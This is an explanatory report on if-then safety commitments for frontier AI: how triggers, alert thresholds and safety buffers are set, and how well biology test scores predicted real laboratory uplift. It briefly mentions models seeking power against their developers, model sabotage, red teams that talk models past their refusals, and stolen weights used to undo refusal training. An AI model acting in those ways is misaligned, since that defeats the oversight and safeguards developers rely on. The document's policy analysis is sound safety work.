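# Leading Indicators and Confirmed Incidents as Triggers for AI Safety Commitments

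## What is an if-then commitment, and what evidence can trigger it?

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule, made before a danger arrives, that if specified evidence appears, work will pause until specified safeguards are in place. In AI safety, the promise usually comes from a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The danger is usually something a future model may be able to do, such as guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The evidence that activates the commitment is called the trigger. Some triggers are leading indicators, which are measurements that developers take to detect a danger before it causes harm, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge. Others are confirmed incidents, which are events in which investigators have established that an AI system caused harm or took an unauthorised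 action in the real world. How much weight each should carry is disputed, because a test score may not reflect a real danger, but waiting for an incident means acting only after harm or an unauthorised action has occurred.

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes the general form of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky, who helped develop the first policies of this kind in 2023, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in Anthropic and OpenAI. The term, which he credits to an earlier paper, is now widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats if-then commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish.

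In Karnofsky's example, the trigger is a model whose interactive advice could give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon of mass destruction. He suggests a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

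Besides a trigger and a response, a working commitment needs a deadline and someone to decide whether the trigger has fired. It is often unclear who decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, urges OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. Deadlines vary with the level of danger. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model at its "High" level of capability, and also during development for one at "Critical". It is hard to hold anyone to a commitment that lacks these parts. The Future of Life Institute observed that when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive spoke in favour of a possible industry-wide pause in 2026, the proposals left open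 what would trigger the pause, what would lift it and who would adjudicate.

### From the first policies to twelve frameworks

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modelled the policy's graded levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and committed to pause whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to meet the safety procedures for the next level. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Under that version, OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored the model's risk after safeguards as "medium" or below, and would develop it further only if the score was "high" or below.

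Between the two, the UK government recommended the same scheme in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published ahead of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The scheme involves fixing thresholds in advance, tying specific safeguards to each, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The government also recommended that triggers rest on specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

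The idea became a common pledge on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them. "In the extreme", the companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. They may base the thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, which could include incidents as well as test results.

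Fortune (2024) pointed out that the pledge had no legal force and named no specific thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed it in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that regulation would have to accompany it. California has since introduced some regulation through Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds in it.

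Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and helped originate these policies. Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for development. METR had also counted twelve companies in March 2025, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still used that figure in July 2026. That month, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, a Seoul signatory), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework.

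Companies have rewritten their policies a good deal, even though the total has stayed steady. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy that are newer than the one in the December count. The Future of Life Institute judges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

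### Why believers and doubters could both sign

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years and people who doubt it will ever come tend to disagree about any precaution that costs money today. An if-then commitment delays most of the cost until its trigger occurs. Karnofsky argues that those who expect dangerous AI soon can therefore expect serious safeguards soon, while the doubters can expect to pay for little more than some testing. The two groups don't have to agree on whether or when dangerous AI will come, only that a company should not sell open access to a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon.

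If-then commitments are also useful in practice because a company that knows which safeguards it will have to put in place can start on them early. Anthropic said its security and misuse teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its third safety level.

This bargain depends on both sides recognising when the trigger has been met. If the evidence is open to interpretation, they will argue over whether a test result counts, much as they argued before over whether danger was near. The British standard, which calls for observations on which several observers would agree, is meant to prevent that, but the companies have not met it. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graders who scored twelve frameworks found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

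Karnofsky concedes that people on both sides will reject the compromise. Some who think the risk is huge and imminent will find no version cautious enough, because testers can probably never rule out that a model has a dangerous ability. Others hold that nobody can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of an innovation ahead of time. He also accepts that a company may want an escape clause in case a less careful rival is about to overtake it, which makes the commitment easier to adopt but also easier to abandon.

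### The range of possible triggers

Evidence about the novice and the biological weapon could reach a developer at several stages, listed below from earliest to latest. In practice the stages overlap, because a demanding laboratory study can take until after the model is on sale to produce results.

The earliest evidence is available before there is a model to test. A developer may forecast that its next model will match an expert adviser in biology. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to tighten security if it reached, or expected to reach, its "high" level. Regulators have used the amount of computation in training as a rough substitute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a former US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model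 (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Computation is easy to count and available early, but two models trained with the same amount may differ widely in their knowledge of pathogens.

Once a model exists, testers can try a quick proxy test, such as a set of questions on biology and chemistry. The test is deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails would probably make a poor adviser, but one that passes may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. Anthropic's testers allowed for this when they assessed Claude 3 in 2024 by deliberately setting a low threshold. If the model passed, they would consult experts and read the transcripts closely to determine whether the risk was real or the threshold was too cautious.

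A demanding test measures more directly whether a model gives novices dangerous help. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. This would be too dangerous to run, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. In some, participants attempt comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in. In others, a human expert plays the part of a future AI over chat so that researchers can see where advice helps most.

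Anthropic ran a smaller comparison for Claude 3, in which people answered harmful biological questions. Those with the unsafeguarded model were faster and slightly more accurate than those with internet search alone, while a group with the safeguarded model showed no change. This is evidence of how much a model helps with written answers, but not with laboratory work.

Testers may also see dangerous behaviour directly. A red team, a group that deliberately attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can pose as the novice and try to persuade the finished model to answer requests it should refuse. If the team succeeds, the developer learns that the safeguards would fail against a real user, which a capability score alone cannot show. But the testers are still playing a role, and a doubter can reply that few real attackers would have their skill or patience.

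A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. Suppose a user with violent intent obtains usable guidance from a commercially available model, but a supplier becomes suspicious and refuses the order for materials. Nobody is hurt, but a real attacker has exposed a failure that the tests may have missed. Others can learn from the event only if someone reports it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

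An attempt becomes a confirmed incident if the attacker releases an agent, some people fall ill, and investigators recover his conversations with the model and establish that its advice got him past a step that had stopped him before. Confirmation takes time, and until it is complete, the company can argue that a textbook would have helped him just as much.

The last kind of evidence is confirmed mass harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, the California law and New York's RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Karnofsky uses a far larger reference point, the Covid-19 pandemic, which caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths. Few people would still dispute the danger by this stage, but a pause could only prevent further attacks.

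### What early and late evidence cost

Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. A trigger can prevent a harm only if its lead time is longer than the time that the safeguards take to put in place:

lead time > time needed for safeguards

For the novice threat, the right-hand side is large because it covers protecting the weights against theft and building controls that withstand determined users. If a developer has already published the weights, there may be no effective response, because nobody can recall the copies. Both points favour early triggers, so some companies start to act at an alert threshold, a lower level on a practical test which indicates that the capability threshold may be near.

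An early trigger can raise a false alarm, firing when the danger is absent, or a late alarm, firing only after the danger is present or not at all. A false alarm might occur if a model scored well on biology questions because it had memorised similar ones from its training data. The developer would then hold back a useful product that could not have helped anyone build a weapon. A late alarm might occur if testers prompted a model poorly or denied it tools that a real user would have, since a dangerous model may then get a low score. The largest Claude 3 model did worse than its predecessor on some biological design tests, and Anthropic suspected that its testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability.

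Confirmed incidents are harder to dispute than leading indicators, and they can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. How much warning they give depends on the harm in question. A small, failed attack, for example, can be early evidence of a larger one. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments suit risks where prevention is feasible and important, and that harms which build up through many smaller events may be better handled by noticing them and reacting. The World Internet Conference makes a similar distinction. It assigns prompt response and containment to harms that are frequent and spread fast, and capability thresholds set before deployment to harms whose consequences may be wide and hard to reverse.

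A biological attack could cause irreversible harm, so the case for acting early is strong. But when Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biological risk from estimates of expected harm, they found the available evidence too limited to support one. Early evidence is open to dispute even for the threat that developers have studied most, and the evidence that would settle the dispute could come from an attack.

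## How is a feared harm turned into a measurable trigger?

A developer can only test whether a model completes particular tasks, not whether it would cause a catastrophe, so it has to work backwards in six steps from the harm it fears to a task and a score. It describes how the harm could come about (the threat model) and decides how much added risk it would tolerate. It then works out what a model would have to be able to do to push the risk past that level (the capability threshold). Next it designs a test for that ability, sets an alert threshold at a score below the capability threshold, and decides how it will respond when a model reaches the alert threshold.

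Companies have mostly published their capability thresholds and responses without the reasoning behind them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, found little explanation in the companies' frameworks of how they chose their thresholds. He did not criticize them for this, since thorough research could have taken years while the models kept improving. But outsiders cannot easily correct a threshold without knowing the assumptions behind it.

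### From a threat to a tolerable risk

A threat model sets out who might cause the harm, what they would have to do, and what currently stops them. Two threats that involve the same kind of weapon can call for different thresholds. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. They lack the know-how, and a model becomes dangerous when it can supply a significant part of what they are missing. Another threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates that wants to develop a new weapon. Its obstacle is recruiting one of the few leading specialists who could do the work (Anthropic suggests there are hundreds), so a model becomes dangerous when it can stand in for such a specialist.

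The developer then has to decide how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this limit a risk threshold and define it by the likelihood and severity of a harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Other industries already use such limits. American aviation regulators hold that a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI companies also accept some risk whenever they release a model, but Koessler and colleagues saw no sign that the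 companies had set such limits.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do but not how much harm would follow. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because they concern the harm itself, and capability thresholds easier to evaluate reliably. They therefore want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first choose a risk threshold, then build a risk model that maps how a model's abilities and other factors could lead to the harm. It would use the risk model to find the ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the threshold, and to identify safeguards that could bring the risk back down. The company would rely mainly on the capability threshold for everyday decisions. Training computation would have a smaller role, as a first filter for which models to examine more closely.

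A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the threat model. Suppose a regulator would tolerate an extra 1 percent chance per year of a successful biological attack by a novice. For small risks, we can write:

added risk per year ≈ attempts per year × added chance of success per attempt

If one novice makes a serious attempt every ten years, a model reaches the limit when it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If ten novices try every year, it reaches the limit when it adds 0.1 percentage points (10 × 0.001 = 0.01). The same tolerated risk gives two capability thresholds that differ by a factor of 100. Karnofsky's suggestion of a 10 percent chance of success for a determined novice would be reasonable if attempts are rare, but far too lax if they are common.

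Nobody knows the number of attempts with much confidence, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They add that a company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Setting the limit also requires value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. Even so, setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the test results, that the risk was acceptable all along. It also helps the company spend similar effort on similar risks. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to choose the limits, and expect risk thresholds to matter more if the estimates improve. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues failed to derive a common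 biological threshold from expected harm, which suggests that the estimates still need to improve.

### Which capabilities deserve a threshold

Karnofsky starts from the capabilities. He calls an ability that should set off strong and possibly costly safeguards a tripwire, which is another name for a capability threshold, and proposes five criteria for choosing one:

1. There is a plausible threat model, in which a widely available model with this ability and no special safeguards would add to the risks society already faces.
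2. Cutting the risk to a low level could require challenging safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high.
4. The description of the ability is clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
5. The ability might emerge relatively soon.

For the third criterion, Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing a catastrophe that costs society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of causing one that costs more than $10 billion. This is a rough risk threshold that combines severity and likelihood, so a smaller catastrophe qualifies only if it is more likely. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion and a 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion both come to an expected loss of $1 billion. In principle, Karnofsky writes, the safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, and the cost should include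 the benefits people lose when a developer delays or restricts a useful model.

The damage estimate also has to allow for how society would respond once it saw the danger. Karnofsky's example is a model that helps criminals commit fraud on a large scale. Early cases might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the losses grew very large. Fraud would then fail the third criterion even if it were common.

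The second criterion excludes dangers that are easy to remedy, because a developer can apply the remedy as soon as the risk seems plausible. A conditional promise is more useful when the safeguards need long preparation or even new research. Karnofsky gives three examples: making a model refuse dangerous requests even from users who try to trick it, protecting its weights from determined thieves, and gaining assurance that it will not seek power against its developer's wishes.

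To judge what AI might soon be able to do, he mostly considers abilities that some humans already have. He imagines the AI as a remote worker who can write code and use the internet but cannot act as a spy in person. He arrives at six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, where one is helping a non-expert and the other is helping a moderately resourced state programme. Two concern cyber operations, where one is strengthening such a state's capabilities and the other is greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. The fifth is a dramatic fall in the cost of professional persuasion, and the sixth is the automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research.

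Karnofsky offers the list as a sketch, and a developer with its own criteria may choose differently. OpenAI also has five criteria, and counts a capability as relevant only if it meets them all, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Yet OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moves persuasion out of the framework and leaves it to other policies, such as the company's restrictions on political campaigning.

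### Why failing an easy test is more informative than passing one

After describing a dangerous ability, a developer needs a test for it. Karnofsky recommends starting with a "limit eval" (short for evaluation), the hardest test that developers could in principle run within a year or so and use for important decisions. For the novice threat, the test might require an amateur to complete a harmless task as hard as making the weapon, with the model's guidance. Such a test is slow and expensive, but a developer can keep it in reserve in case its models improve rapidly. It also gives the designers of cheaper tests a definite target.

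A test that is easy to run, such as a set of biology questions, should measure something a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval. A model that fails the test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it.

Some more invented numbers make the asymmetry clear. Suppose the developer gives a new model a 10 percent chance of having the dangerous ability before testing it. A model with the ability would pass the questions 98 percent of the time, and a model without it would pass 50 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives:

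chance of danger after a fail = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.4 percent

chance of danger after a pass = (0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 18 percent

A fail reduces the chance that a model is dangerous more than twentyfold, while a pass less than doubles it. If models improve until 95 percent of those without the dangerous ability also pass, a pass raises the chance from 10 percent to only about 10.3 percent. This is why Karnofsky expects easy tests to stop giving either reassurance or a clear sign of danger as models advance. A fail is also reassuring only if dangerous models rarely fail, which depends on how well the testers bring out what a model can do.

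Even a model that succeeds at the limit eval under controlled conditions could add little to real-world risk, but no practical test would remain to settle whether it does. Karnofsky argues that a developer in this position should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it, even if the safeguards are costly.

A developer must therefore decide what to do with a model that has passed the easy tests but has not yet faced the hardest ones. It could wait for proof of danger, or respond as soon as it can no longer rule the danger out. OpenAI took the second, more cautious course with its model Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, based on internal tests and expert assessments. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical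 capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

Anthropic has used a similar standard since October 2024, when it replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. By February 2026 that argument had become hard to make for the AI research threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It did not have to rely on that judgement alone, because it had already committed to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Responding this early is easier when the response is a report than when it is a pause in development, which would disrupt the company far more and give it a stronger motive to insist on proof.

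### How early the alert has to come

How far below the danger level the alert threshold should be depends on how fast models improve and how long the developer needs to prepare.

Let L be the danger level and A the alert threshold. Let d be the number of months in which ability doubles, and t the number of months that testing and preparation take together. If ability grows steadily, a model line at level A will reach this level after t months:

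A × 2^(t/d)

The safeguards will be ready just in time if this equals L, so the alert threshold has to be:

A = L / 2^(t/d)

The gap between A and L is the safety buffer. For example, researchers can measure cyber ability by the length of the tasks that a model completes about half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. Suppose the danger level is 20-hour tasks and t is nine months, which might include three months between rounds of testing, one month to run the tests and five months to build safeguards. The interval between tests counts because a model could cross the alert threshold the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one.

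If ability doubles every 8 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/8), or about 2.2, during the nine months, so the alert must come at about 9.2 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 3.8, and the alert must come at about 5.3 hours. Both growth rates are assumptions for this example.

The alert threshold needs a further margin for measurement error. If testers might miss a third of a model's ability, its true level could be 1.5 times what they measure, so the developer should divide the threshold by 1.5 as well. The threshold should also be lower when testing is less frequent. The table gives the alert threshold, in hours, for a danger level of 20 hours.

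| Doubling time | 9 months needed | 9 months needed, with a 1.5-fold error margin | 12 months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 9.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 4.7 months | 5.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The last column shows what happens if the developer tests every six months instead of every three and changes nothing else. Anthropic made this change in 2024 because testing every three months had led to rushed work. A longer interval may be worthwhile because better testing can reduce the error margin, but it uses up lead time that the developer has to recover by setting a lower alert.

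The developer also has to guess the doubling time in advance. Suppose it expects 8 months and sets the alert at 9.2 hours, but ability doubles every 4.7 months. The models will reach the danger level a little over five months after the alert, almost four months before the safeguards are ready. If the developer instead expects 4.7 months and sets the alert at 5.3 hours, but the true doubling time is 8 months, it gets about 15 months of warning when it needed nine. It may then pay for safeguards sooner than necessary, or its staff may stop taking the alert seriously.

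Steady growth is a simplification, because ability jumps with each new model. A model that manages 9-hour tasks would not set off an alert at 9.2 hours. If its successor could manage tasks 2.3 times as long, it would pass both the alert and the 20-hour danger level at once. A developer can guard against this by testing models during training and forecasting the next model's results.

Anthropic's first policy called for a fixed buffer, a sixfold gap in training scale between the models it had tested and the next threshold. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this gap, and that its methods could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. In October 2024, the company replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates of how further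 scaling would affect its models.

Another weakness of a fixed ratio is that the buffer lasts for less time as progress speeds up. In Anthropic's current policy, an example of baseline progress is a ninefold yearly increase in the effective scale of training, from three times the computation and three times the efficiency. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last just under ten months (log 6 / log 9 ≈ 0.82 years). If progress became twice as fast by Anthropic's definition, the yearly increase would be 81-fold and the same buffer would last just under five months.

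### A threshold for the pace of progress

AI systems that do AI research could bring about such a change, and alerts for other dangers would then come too late. Anthropic gives a related reason for its automated research threshold, saying that such research could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

The company will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It will also consider it met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal pace, with two years' progress in one. The company measures this doubling against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computation, must plausibly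 account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

This definition contains more numbers than Anthropic's biological ones, yet the company has found it difficult to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. An error of less than 2 percent would move that result past two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed what it calls an "early warning threshold". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations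 leaned towards thinking that they had not.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on an expectation. Zinner sees this as an advantage because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already over. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

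A forecast can thus give more lead time than a test, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. The British government has called for triggers that observers can agree on, but this is of little help when most observers cannot see the information.

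### What the current frameworks require

Anthropic's latest policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, notes that the framework gives no details of the capability tests and does not yet specify the responses to "Critical" capability.

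| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons; substituting for scarce experts on novel ones; the opportunity and ability to commit serious sabotage; automated research | "High": could amplify existing routes to severe harm. "Critical": could open unprecedented new ones. The main categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
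| Alert level | None separate from the thresholds; Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure ones may be sensible for automated research | "High" comes before "Critical"; in August 2026 OpenAI gave public notice once it could not rule out "Critical" |
| Timing of assessments | A report on risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | No details of the capability tests |
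| Required response | Maintain or improve existing protections against weapons misuse; for automated research, log and monitor all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects, assess alignment and obtain external review | "High": safeguards before deployment. "Critical": safeguards during development as well |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reached one of them, as Karnofsky quoted it in 2024, if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats and so do more severe harm than by other means. He objected that such language leaves much room for interpretation. One tester might think a model "significantly" enables an amateur if it saves a week of library research, while another might require that it help fix a failed experiment. Anthropic's present threshold for known weapons also uses the word "significantly".

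Cyberattacks are one of OpenAI's main categories, but Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for them. The same hacking ability could therefore trigger a commitment at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

The responses also differ in firmness. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. For automated research, the recommendations include making a strong argument that even state-backed thieves would be unlikely to steal a model's weights. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious projects that explore how to reach that kind of security.

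Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It would then wait until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. Both triggers depend partly on the state of rival companies, which Anthropic can't measure by testing its own models. It accepts that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

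## How well do test results predict real danger?

Some faults in a test raise the score and cause false alarms, while others lower it and delay the alarm, so a developer needs to know which kind its test has. The best evidence on this comes from biology, where researchers have compared written tests with work in a real laboratory, and from hacking, where a government institute published test results a few months before AI agents broke into real systems.

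### From written questions to the laboratory

In early 2025, models began to beat specialists on written tests of practical biology. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the people behind a later laboratory trial. Companies had relied on such tests to rule out danger, so once models passed them, someone had to find out whether a beginner could use the models to do the laboratory work.

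*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

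The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of the kind laboratories use to carry genes. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on written and computer-based tasks, with models of the same generation. Access to the models multiplied the novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The study was small, with ten people on the written questions and 47 on the programming tasks, but the effect was large. The table compares some of the study's written-test scores with the success rates from the laboratory trial.

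| Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written, Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written, Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Growing human cells (laboratory, Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | No expert group |
| All three core tasks (laboratory, Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | No expert group |

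With the models' help, novices outscored the experts on both written tests, but the models did not help them finish the laboratory sequence. Forecasters had generally expected the models to help there too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters for predictions before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in other fields, came closest, with 8 and 16 percent.

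The trial suggests that a company that tightened its safeguards in mid-2025 because of scores on written tests was responding to a false alarm, but the evidence for this is weaker than the headline figures imply.

### What a null result of this size can exclude

Only nine people completed the core sequence. The success rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI access doing anything from cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to multiplying them by about two and a half.

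Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the much lower success rate they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would be a rise from 6.6 percent to about 17.5 percent.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent. (The earlier interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, and a very large one looks unlikely.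 But the forecasters' median expectation, 27 percent success with AI against 12 percent without, is a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside both intervals. The evidence that they misjudged how much the models would help is therefore weak, although they clearly misjudged how hard the work was.

How much this result reassures a regulator depends on the threshold. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a regulator who expected one attempt every ten years could tolerate a model that added 10 percentage points to a novice's chance of success. The top of the trial's interval is 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate, or about 17 percent. That is nearly 11 points above the internet group, so the trial narrowly fails to rule out a breach of even this loose limit.

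With ten attempts a year, the tolerable increase was only 0.1 percentage points. By a standard sample-size formula, a trial would need nearly a million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 6.7 percent, compared with about 320 in each group for a doubling to 13.2 percent. If attempts are common, no practical laboratory trial can show that a model is below the threshold.

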